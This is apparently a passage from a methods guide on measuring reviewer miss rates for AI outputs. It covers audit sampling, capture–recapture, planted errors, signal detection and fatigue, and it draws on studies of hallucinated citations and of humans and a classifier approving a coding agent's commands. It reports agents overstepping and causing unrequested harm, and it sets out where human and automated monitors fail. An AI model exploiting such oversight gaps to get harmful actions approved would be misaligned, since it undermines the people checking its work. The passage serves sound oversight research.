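A miss rate can't be calculated from these totals. Charlotin includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI and, with some exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He notes that the full set of fake citations is necessarily larger. A false citation reaches the list only if the person filing the document misses it, an opponent, clerk or judge catches it, and the court writes about it. When a lawyer deletes a false citation before filing, there is no record of it, so the list leaves out these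 catches as well as most of the misses. The increase in cases may reflect more carelessness, more AI-drafted filings or more judges who know what to look for.

A fabricated case is also easier to prove than a misdescribed one, because it takes one search to show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to show that it doesn't support the argument. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used over 1,000 court filings to identify five types of citation error, ranging from cases that don't exist to real cases that the filer misdescribes, and then built a test from them. Incident records can show which errors occur and how they got through, so a team can use them to decide what to look for in an audit or which errors to plant in a test.

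### When the sample was chosen because something looked wrong

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manual ones and 2.4% of the automated ones. This comparison comes closer to a measurement because it includes harm that nobody had reported. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

But the result depends on what Anthropic's safety pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 100 in each contained serious harm, all of which the pipeline flagged. If it flagged about 1,590 manual sessions and 4,170 automated ones in total, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if automated sessions are longer and contain more that the pipeline could flag. The comparison could also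 be biased against the automated mode, because people may choose it for bigger and riskier jobs.

The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users had chosen the mode themselves. An AI model graded the harm, and some commands in "manual" sessions may have run under an allow-rule without anyone seeing them. The result is decent evidence that manual approval lets serious harm through, but weaker evidence about how the two modes compare. Grading a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode would remove much of the doubt.

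Selection is harder to spot in test sets that come from logs. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped and either an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. The check missed 17% of them. The set includes only errors that somebody noticed, and the check might miss a much larger share of the errors that nobody noticed. For the same reason, the set can't show how often Anthropic's employees miss such actions.

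### Auditing approvals and rejections

To get a miss rate from ordinary work, someone has to re-review random samples of both approvals and rejections.

1. Take all the outputs that reviewers decided on in a fixed period, and separate approvals from rejections.
2. Draw a random sample from each group. Nobody should pick cases because they look interesting.
3. Mix the two samples and hide the original decisions, so that the auditor can't simply agree with them.
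4. Have a specialist establish the correct verdict on each output.
5. Scale each result up to the size of its group, then divide the estimated misses by the estimated total of wrong outputs.

Suppose reviewers handled 10,000 outputs and rejected 300.

| | Outputs | Audited | Truly wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 300 | 100 | 60 | 180 (catches) |
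| Approved | 9,700 | 485 | 10 | 200 (misses) |

An estimated 380 outputs were wrong and reviewers missed 200 of them, so the miss rate is 53%. The same audit gives a prevalence of 3.8%. The false-alarm rate is about 1.2%, because reviewers rejected 120 of the 9,620 sound outputs.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong because the audit covered one rejection in three but only one approval in twenty. Each wrong output among the audited approvals therefore stands for 20, and each among the audited rejections for three. The auditor found 70 wrong outputs, of which reviewers had missed ten, but a miss rate of 10 in 70, or 14%, ignores this difference in sampling.

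An audit of rejections alone would have found that 60% of the reviewers' objections were correct, but it would not have measured how many errors they missed. Outputs that skipped review belong in a third group with its own sample, if they were logged.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for non-existent references in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and in 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were non-existent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accepted far more manuscripts than they rejected, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation. This isn't a fair measure of the moderators' skill, because their job doesn't include checking reference lists systematically.

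Their figure for journals shows how a sample can leave out errors that journals caught. They located the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. The sample could include only preprints that a journal eventually published. If an editor rejected a paper because of its invented references, that catch isn't counted, so the true share that journals let through may be lower.

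### How far to trust ten errors

The 53% is a rough estimate. It would have been 50% if the auditor had found nine wrong outputs among the approvals instead of ten, and 55% if the auditor had found eleven.

Ten errors in 485 outputs is 2.1%, but a random sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 1.0% to 3.8% (the usual 95% interval, calculated from the binomial distribution). Among 9,700 approvals, that range gives between 96 and 365 misses. With the number of catches held at 180, the miss rate could be anywhere from 35% to 67%.

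The rejections contribute much less uncertainty. Sixty wrong outputs in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of 50% to 70%, or about 149 to 209 catches. With the misses held at 200, the miss rate would range only from 49% to 57%. Allowing for uncertainty in both samples gives an interval of roughly 35% to 68%, hardly wider than the interval from the approvals alone.

Extra auditing should therefore go to the approvals. Checking all 300 rejections would barely narrow the interval, whereas auditing 1,940 approvals instead of 485, and finding 40 errors, would narrow it to about 44% to 60%. Auditing four times as many approvals roughly halves the width, so estimating rare errors precisely takes a large audit. If an audit finds no errors among the approvals, the interval has to be calculated differently, because the estimated miss rate would be zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

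An organisation can reduce the auditing work by sampling riskier approvals more heavily. It might audit every approved command that deletes or uploads something and one in fifty of the rest, then scale up the results for each group separately. An AI checker can help sort the outputs into groups, but it shouldn't decide which outputs are correct. In Liu and colleagues' test, an agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, found 84.4% of the false citations, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models may do better, but an organisation that relies on one would need to measure its accuracy too.

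Human auditors also make errors, and those errors do not cancel out. If the auditor wrongly rejects just 1% of sound outputs, the 475 or so sound approvals in the sample will yield about five false finds. Half of the ten finds could then be false, and the miss rate would be 36%. If the auditor instead makes no false finds but overlooks a fifth of the errors among the approvals, the true number of misses is about 250 and the miss rate is 58%. Another specialist can weed out the false finds with little work, since there are only ten finds to check. Overlooked errors are harder to correct for, because nobody knows which approvals contain them.

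The choice of ground truth can matter more than the sampling. Both large audits of invented references covered medical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. The *Lancet* study identified 4,046 fabricated citations in more than three years of papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimate over 8,000 for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* team counted individual citations it had judged to be fabricated. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of references that match no database had risen above its level before AI writing tools became common, without classifying individual references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) lists database gaps, false positives and real works that nobody has indexed as limits on such audits. An organisation that publishes a miss rate should state how it decided that an output was wrong, in enough detail for someone else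 to repeat it.

### What two reviewers can reveal about the errors neither found

When nobody has enough knowledge or time to establish the correct verdict on every output in a sample, two reviewers can check the same outputs separately. The overlap between the errors they find gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. This method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing some fish, then counting how many in the next catch are marked.

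Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors in a batch of documents and reviewer B finds 30, with 20 in common. B found 20 of A's 40 errors, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. Since B found 30, there should be about 60:

**estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) ÷ errors in common = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60**

Reviewers A and B found 50 different errors between them, out of an estimated 60, so about ten remain unfound. A missed an estimated 20 of the 60, or 33%, and B missed 30, or 50%. The estimated total depends heavily on how many errors both reviewers found, so chance alone could put it anywhere between roughly 50 and 70. If they had found 15 errors in common instead of 20, the estimate would be 80. With 25 in common it would be 48, just above the 45 different errors they would then have found.

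The two reviewers must work without seeing each other's findings. If B reads A's comments first, B may confirm them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total, or skip errors A has already reported, which reduces the overlap and makes the total too high. Someone also has to confirm that the reported errors are real and decide when two differently worded comments refer to the same error.

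Even with those precautions, the formula assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. This is rarely true when reviewers have similar training. If the documents also contained 40 errors that only a pharmacist would recognise, and neither reviewer was a pharmacist, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20. The estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100.

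| | Estimated from the overlap | True |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the batch | 60 | 100 |
| A's miss rate | 33% | 60% |
| B's miss rate | 50% | 70% |
| Errors that both missed | 10 (17%) | 50 (50%) |

The true total lies far outside the range of 50 to 70, because that range accounts for chance variation but not for gaps in knowledge. Repeating the exercise with more documents would narrow the range without bringing the estimate closer to the true total.

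The formula also gives too low a miss rate when every error can be caught but some are harder than others for both reviewers, because the errors they both find are mostly the easy ones. Suppose a batch contains 50 obvious errors, which each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 50 errors, and they have 34 in common, 32 of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 74 errors instead of 100, and a miss rate of 32% for each reviewer instead of 50%.

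Anthropic's experiment with planted commands can be used to test the method, because the company knew how many dangerous commands there were. People blocked 143, the automated check blocked 937, and 137 of the commands were on both lists. The formula puts the total at 978, but there were 1,053, so the estimate is only 7% too low. An undercount distorts the miss rate most for a reviewer who catches nearly everything. The people's miss rate comes out at 85% instead of 86%, while the automated check's comes out at about 4% instead of 11%.

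A capture–recapture total is safer to read as a minimum when two similar people did the reviewing, because their shared blind spots push the estimate down. Human reliability analysts call this tendency to fail on the same items "dependence" and have formulas that adjust for it. A different kind of second reviewer can reduce it. A pharmacist and an editor will share fewer blind spots than two editors, and a developer who runs each command on a copy of the system will catch some harmful commands that look harmless on the screen.

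## Planting known errors to measure the miss rate

Auditing ordinary work is a slow way to find misses, because someone has to check hundreds of sound outputs to find ten wrong ones. A faster method is to place known errors, which researchers call seeded errors, among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers miss. Crime laboratories and airports tested their staff this way long before there were AI outputs to review.

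### Running the test

In 2015, quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, began sending invented cases to the laboratory's own analysts. In these blind tests, the analysts don't know which cases are invented. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme. An organisation that reviews AI outputs would face much the same problems in running such tests.

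An organization first has to choose errors like those its AI system makes. Before inventing any cases, the Houston staff studied real submissions to learn the usual types of evidence, offences, packaging and wording. A software team can draw on incident reports and on errors its reviewers have caught, but errors found by auditing approvals are more valuable because reviewers have already missed them once. The set should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with little difference between omissions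 and factual errors.

Next, somebody other than the reviewers has to establish the ground truth. For blood tests, the Houston staff buy vials with certified alcohol concentrations. For tests on bullets, they can mark each bullet with an ultraviolet pen so that they know afterwards which gun fired it. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) excluded 12 comparisons because the marks were missing or had rubbed off. A team that plants errors in documents also needs a durable record of what it changed, because a reviewer may rewrite the whole passage.

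Planted errors must be frequent enough to measure the miss rate but rare enough not to change the reviewers' job. Suppose a department reviews 10,000 outputs a month, of which 50 are wrong. Adding 50 planted errors doubles the share of wrong outputs to about 1%, while adding 500 raises it to about 5%, ten times the real level. Houston's firearms section aims to plant invented cases equal to about 5% of its monthly caseload, which is one case a month.

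Most of the work goes into hiding the test from the people being tested. The Houston quality staff make up names and addresses, copy the police department's packaging, and submit requests in the names of police officers. Planted AI errors should likewise enter the system before the review screen, so that reviewers see them in the usual format with the AI's usual explanation.

A planted error that gets past the reviewer must not cause harm. The Houston laboratory registers its test fingerprints under aliases in a local database and uses them only in property and nonviolent cases, for which its examiners don't search the state or federal databases. It also checks DNA profiles against an internal list to keep test profiles out of the national database. A hospital that plants a wrong drug dose needs a reliable way to withdraw it after the reviewer approves it and before it reaches the patient.

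Scoring should cover false alarms as well as misses, and the organisers need to decide in advance how to score answers that are neither. In 51 blind firearms cases, Neuman and colleagues found no wrong matches and no wrongly excluded matches, but examiners reported "inconclusive" for 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer. The error rate is zero if those answers are acceptable, as the laboratory holds, and 43% if they count as failures. The same difficulty arises when a reviewer of AI outputs passes a doubtful case to a colleague, because the planted error is stopped only if the colleague rejects it.

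Afterwards the organisers tell the reviewers what they planted, go through the misses with them and remove the test items from the records. This usually works better at the end of a test period than after each item, because immediate feedback can change how people treat the next one.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic used this method to compare human approval of its coding agent's commands with a classifier that decides whether each action may go ahead. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never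 ran anything dangerous.

The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The 95% interval is about 11.6% to 15.8%, which rules out a catch rate as high as one in five for testers like these. They did worse as sessions went on. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six the classifier allowed. Those two figures are enough to rebuild the full table.

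| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116), where their review mattered most. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although with only six catches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Perhaps the classifier missed some commands because they looked harmless, and the testers missed them for the same reason.

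What a second check adds also depends on who has the last word.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 910 | 86.4% |
| Classifier alone | 116 | 11.0% |
| Either one can block | 110 | 10.4% |
| Classifier flags, tester decides | 916 | 87.0% |

Adding a person who can block what the classifier allows lowers the miss rate by about half a percentage point. Letting that person overrule the classifier would remove nearly all of its protection, if people treated flagged commands as these testers treated unflagged ones. People would probably be more careful after a warning, but the study didn't test that, or whether they read less carefully when they know a classifier has already approved the command.

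The 86% figure may not hold for working developers. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The dangerous command also replaced one that belonged to the task, so it may have stood out more than a harmful command an agent produces while working. These differences push the result in opposite directions, and the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

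Planting one error per person gives a good estimate of the average catch rate but doesn't show how people differ. The 143 catches could have come from 14% of testers who would catch every dangerous command, or from testers who would each catch about one in seven. In the first case an employer could select better reviewers, while in the second it would have to change the task. Planting three or four commands per tester would have helped distinguish the two cases.

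Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and its article doesn't list the commands or name the vendor. If most of the commands were of the kinds the classifier is built to block, the 89% would overstate its performance, but the testers would still have approved 910 commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The human result is therefore more reliable than the classifier's, though the classifier's has some outside support. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested the classifier with its own synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

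The article's most serious omission is the testers' false-alarm rate. Someone who rejected one prompt in seven at random would catch about 14% of dangerous commands too.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Reviewers can miss an error because they can't tell the wrong output from a correct one, or because they suspect it but not strongly enough to reject it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these two causes. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for wrong outputs, and that the reviewer rejects an output when this impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and correct outputs make. The response criterion, *c*, describes where the reviewer sets the threshold.

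Both can be calculated from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which are available for an experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). The researchers built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the participants that the AI could be wrong, but not about the planted errors.

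The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. To calculate *d′* and *c*, we first convert each percentage into a *z*-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. The *z*-score is 0 for 50%, −0.15 for 44% and −1.28 for 10%.

**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13**

**c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72**

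A *d′* of zero would mean that the experts couldn't tell wrong scores from correct ones. Their 1.13 indicates a moderate ability to do so. The positive *c* means that they leaned towards accepting the AI's scores. The formulas assume that the experts' impressions of wrong and correct scores follow bell curves of equal width, which seems reasonable here. A *d′* of 1.13 then implies that a planted error should get a lower agreement mark than a correct score about 79% of the time, and Dong and colleagues measured 77%.

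The next table keeps the experts' sensitivity at 1.13 and moves only the threshold. The first and last rows are calculated, not observed.

| Threshold for objecting | *c* | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 29% | 71% | 29% |
| As in the experiment | 0.72 | 10% | 44% | 56% |
| Strict | 1.49 | 2% | 18% | 82% |

Reviewers who miss 29% of errors and reviewers who miss 82% can be equally good at telling errors from sound outputs. The first group would object to more than a quarter of the sound outputs, which few employers would tolerate. A miss rate quoted without the false-alarm rate leaves out how often reviewers wrongly objected to sound outputs to achieve it.

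This is why it matters that Anthropic's study is missing the rate at which testers wrongly rejected harmless prompts. If that rate was 0.5%, their *d′* was about 1.5, higher than that of the video experts, and they missed dangerous commands mainly because they were reluctant to object. If it was 3%, their *d′* was about 0.8. If it was 13.6%, their *d′* was zero, meaning they couldn't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. A clearer warning might help reviewers who are reluctant to object, but those who can't tell the difference need training or reassignment.

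Dong and colleagues also found that experts changed only 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error, against 17% when it was correct. They conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. The experts had formed their scores before seeing the AI's, so keeping their own was often the right response to an AI score they distrusted. In a workplace where the AI's score stands unless someone changes it, however, noticing an error without acting on it would be a failure. A test there should count a catch only when the reviewer takes the action that stops the error, since counting errors that reviewers noticed but let stand could make the review look much more effective than it is.

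### Real errors are rarer than planted ones

People miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some experiments where at most 10% of displays contained one. Experiments with radiologists and airport security officers have also found this effect.

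People seem to miss more errors when errors are rare mainly because they become less willing to object. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, searchers grew much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed on average. The estimate of how much more reluctant they became may be too high, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data. The direction of the shift is well established, since larger studies also found that searchers became more reluctant.

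Seeded tests usually contain far more errors than real work does. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 AI scores, more than one in four. If only one score in 200 were wrong, the same experts would probably demand stronger evidence before objecting and catch fewer than 44% of the errors.

One solution is to plant errors rarely and spread them over many reviewers, as Anthropic did by planting one command per session. The other is to measure sensitivity in a test with plenty of errors, then combine it with the false-alarm rate from ordinary work, which an organisation can estimate by auditing its rejections. If the video experts wrongly rejected 2% of sound scores in their daily work, their predicted catch rate would be 18%, as shown in the last row of the table. The organisation should check this prediction by planting a few errors at the real rate, because sensitivity did change in some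 of the individual studies that Caruso and colleagues combined.

Rarity may also affect reviewers of AI outputs differently. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened their idea of what belonged in it. This is roughly the opposite of the usual effect, in which people miss more of what is rare. The usual effect was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, presumably because people kept hearing that they had been right to find nothing. Someone who approves an agent's commands is sorting as much as searching and seldom gets feedback, so the rise from 7% to 30% should not be applied directly to AI review.

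Planting errors can itself make people better at finding them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. Extra trials with a known target, followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets they found. In one version, with the extra trials split 80 to 20 between the two letters, the overall catch rate rose from 68% to 76%. But when all the extra trials contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew students' gaze towards shapes like the letter they had been shown most often.

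A reviewer who regularly sees planted deletion commands may get better at spotting deletions but no better at spotting data leaks. The miss rate is also measured while errors are being planted, and it may rise if the planting stops. An organisation can deal with this by planting errors permanently and varying their kind, so that test conditions match ordinary working conditions. However, it shouldn't count on planted errors to make reviewers more vigilant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into simulated screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen, and in earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms as well as correct detections.

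### Planted errors may be easier or odder than real ones

Airports have the most experience with this problem. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

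In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more of the real items. Overall, though, screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. Projection scores are therefore a good way to compare screeners or follow them over time, if each has seen enough projections (about 100 for a rough comparison). But the scores overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

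Some projected threats look wrong. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed things. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how much such flaws help screeners find the threats. They showed 83 screeners images from a set of 600 whose flaws other screeners had rated. About one projected image in six had a visible flaw. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Visible flaws therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference in miss rate between projected threats and covert tests, where the real items may have been harder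 to see.

Planted items also become too easy when they are repeated. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each type of X-ray machine used a library of about 1,000 threat images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the images. A company that plants the same twenty bad commands every month will have this problem much sooner.

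The difficulty of planted AI errors can vary even more than that of planted bombs. The video experts caught 29% of the altered scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Their overall catch rate of 44% is an average over the mixture that Dong and colleagues happened to plant. If an audit found that 70% of real errors were off by two points, 20% by three and 10% by four, the catch rate for that mixture would be:

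**0.70 × 29% + 0.20 × 41% + 0.10 × 55% = 34%**

Reweighting in this way would give a miss rate of 66% instead of 56%. It takes little work, but it requires an audit to find the real mixture of errors, and it can't give a catch rate for kinds of error that nobody planted. Dong and colleagues removed eight of their 34 altered scores, because the experts' own scores gave no clear answer or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This screening made the ground truth more reliable, although a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments made the final decisions. But it also removed errors that people are especially likely to miss. One of the unaltered videos put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the explanation on their first viewing, and one said they didn't know enough to judge.

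An organisation can keep planted errors that even a competent reviewer could not be expected to catch, if it scores them separately from those the reviewer should have caught. It can also run a small number of expensive, highly realistic tests alongside the cheap ones, as airports do. If reviewers miss 12% of the routine planted errors and 21% of the carefully made ones, a safety plan should assume a miss rate of 21%.

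### Reviewers who know about the tests

People tend to work more carefully when they know that someone is checking. In 1977 a national study of crime laboratories sent out some samples as declared tests and disguised others as routine submissions. Hundl and colleagues recount that the laboratories made more false matches and missed more true ones on the disguised samples. Because both kinds of error increased, a change of threshold alone can't explain the difference. The analysts seem to have done better work on the tests than on their ordinary cases.

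Disguising the planted errors well removes much of this advantage. Between 2015 and 2018, the Houston laboratory completed 901 blind cases, and its analysts recognised 51 of them, or about 6%, as tests. Recognition at that rate would change the measured miss rate little, even if reviewers caught every planted error they recognised and caught it only for that reason. For example, if reviewers miss 300 of 1,000 planted errors and recognise 57 others, their miss rate is 30% overall and 32% on the 943 they took for real work. The organisers can make this correction if they ask reviewers to report any item they believe is a test.

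Reviewers who know that some items are tests may work differently throughout the programme, and disguising the planted errors cannot prevent this. Airport screeners know that the system monitors them. Anthropic's testers knew they were in a study, and the video experts were told to verify the AI's scores instead of copying them. All of this probably lowers the miss rate, so on this account the miss rates of 86% and 56% are more likely to be too low than too high. As with rarity, the remedy is to keep running the programme until the tests become part of the job. Telling staff that the programme exists, but not when or what it will plant, also avoids the resentment that a secret test could cause.

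Permanent testing can teach reviewers that anything alarming is a drill. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection. Similarly, a developer who has seen thirty harmless planted deletion commands might start approving deletions, assuming the system will prevent any damage. Reviewers should therefore have to handle a rejected item as a real error before the review screen shows whether it was planted.

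Attaching consequences to scores also affects the measurement. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose projection scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. A reviewer who loses pay for missed errors, but nothing for false alarms, can improve their score by rejecting more of everything. The video experts could have raised their catch rate from 44% to 71%, without judging videos any better, by objecting to 29% of the correct scores instead of 10%. The kind of threat projection used at that airport could not have detected such a change, because it recorded only hits and misses. The number of rejected bags is no substitute for a false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. Some other systems can count false alarms because they insert complete images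 of bags, including harmless ones. A team testing reviewers of AI outputs can do the same by mixing the planted errors with outputs that a specialist has confirmed are correct.

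## Measuring the effect of fatigue, time pressure, interfaces and AI advice

A miss rate measured with planted errors on a quiet morning may not hold at the end of a night shift with two hundred outputs still to review. An organisation can measure how much a condition matters by running the same test with and without it.

### Changing one condition at a time

Auditing ordinary work won't show whether fatigue makes reviewers miss more errors in their fourth hour than in their first, because people may leave the difficult outputs until last, or the most careful reviewers may go home early.

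A better test uses two sets of outputs, A and B, each containing planted errors and outputs that a specialist has confirmed are sound. The company picks half of its reviewers at random to check set A in the first hour and set B in the fourth. The other half do the reverse. Because each set is checked in both hours, a difference in error rates between the hours can't be due to one set being harder.

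Suppose reviewers miss 30% of wrong outputs in the first hour and 40% in the fourth. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs they wrongly reject, helps to explain the rise. If it falls from 5% to 3% over the same period, their sensitivity (*d′*) hardly changes, from 2.17 to 2.13, and they have mainly become less willing to object. If it rises from 5% to 8%, *d′* drops to 1.66, and they have become worse at telling wrong outputs from sound ones.

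If the verdicts were independent, the company would need about 350 planted errors in each hour for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. It may need more if only a few reviewers take part, because each person's habits then affect many verdicts.

The scoring also has to be the same in both conditions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people who judged items with and without AI help, and found two scoring faults in their own data. They took the most common answer among an item's raters as the group's verdict. On one dataset, leftover answers from an earlier stage gave each question about seven votes without help, but only about three with it. Larger groups vote more accurately. If each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote among three people is right 78% of the time, and among seven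 people 87%. The extra votes were enough to reverse the apparent effect of the help. On another dataset, the software that read the answers discarded 26% of the unassisted ones because of their formatting, but fewer than 0.1% of those from one of the assisted groups. Shi and colleagues corrected both faults before calculating their results.

### Fatigue and repetition

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators overlooked signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare times it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many tasks where people wait for rare signals. Dangerous commands are also rare when people approve an agent's commands, but the reviewer has to answer every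 prompt instead of watching a dial, so the decline may be larger or smaller.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, participants blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked the same share throughout, which suggests that the decline didn't happen just because later commands were harder to recognise.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Hasty testers may also reach more prompts. Someone who reads every command might answer 30 in a session, while someone who clicks through them answers 80. The late group could therefore contain more hasty testers, which could explain the whole decline even if nobody's attention faded. Suppose careful testers block 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones block 2%, however many prompts they have already answered. If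 five in six of the early group are careful, that group blocks 17%. If only one in six of the late group is careful, that group blocks 5%.

Anthropic could rule this out by choosing the position of the dangerous command at random before each session, then comparing only testers who went on to answer more than 50 prompts. All of these testers would have got that far, but some would have seen the command early and others late. Anthropic says only that the command appeared partway through the session.

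It also doesn't give the number of testers in each group. Since the overall catch rate was 13.6%, the late group was probably no more than about 28% of the testers, or 300 people. If the late group had 200 people, ten blocked the command, and the true rate could be from 2% to 9%. If that group had 40, two did, and the true rate could be from under 1% to 17%, a range that includes the early group's rate.

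A real decline within each person could still have a cause other than tiredness. After 50 harmless prompts, testers may expect the next one to be harmless and become less willing to object, as people do when targets are rare. If their false-alarm rate fell from 3% to 0.5% over the session, their *d′* stayed at 0.93 and only their willingness to object changed. If their false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, their *d′* fell from 0.93 to 0.24. We can't tell which happened without the testers' false-alarm rates.

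An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some randomly chosen testers a ten-minute break after 40 prompts. Others would keep working but see an obviously dangerous command and learn that it was real. If the break restores the catch rate, the testers were tired. If only the dangerous command restores it, they had stopped expecting danger, and more breaks would not help.

### Time pressure

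People who decide faster usually make more errors, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. To measure it, researchers need to assign time limits at random, for example 10, 20 or 40 seconds per output. The times reviewers choose themselves are misleading, because people spend longer on the hardest outputs and may get more of those wrong. Shi and colleagues found that some kinds of AI help greatly increased the time raters spent on each item without consistently making them more accurate.

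Whether slower reviewing is worthwhile depends on how many more errors reviewers catch for the extra time. Suppose they miss 50% of errors when they have 10 seconds per output and 25% when they have 30 (both percentages are invented). With 100,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, reviewers with the longer limit catch 125 more errors and work 556 more hours, or about four and a half hours for each extra error caught. That is a small amount of work to stop an error that deletes a customer database, but a large amount to catch a misspelt name.

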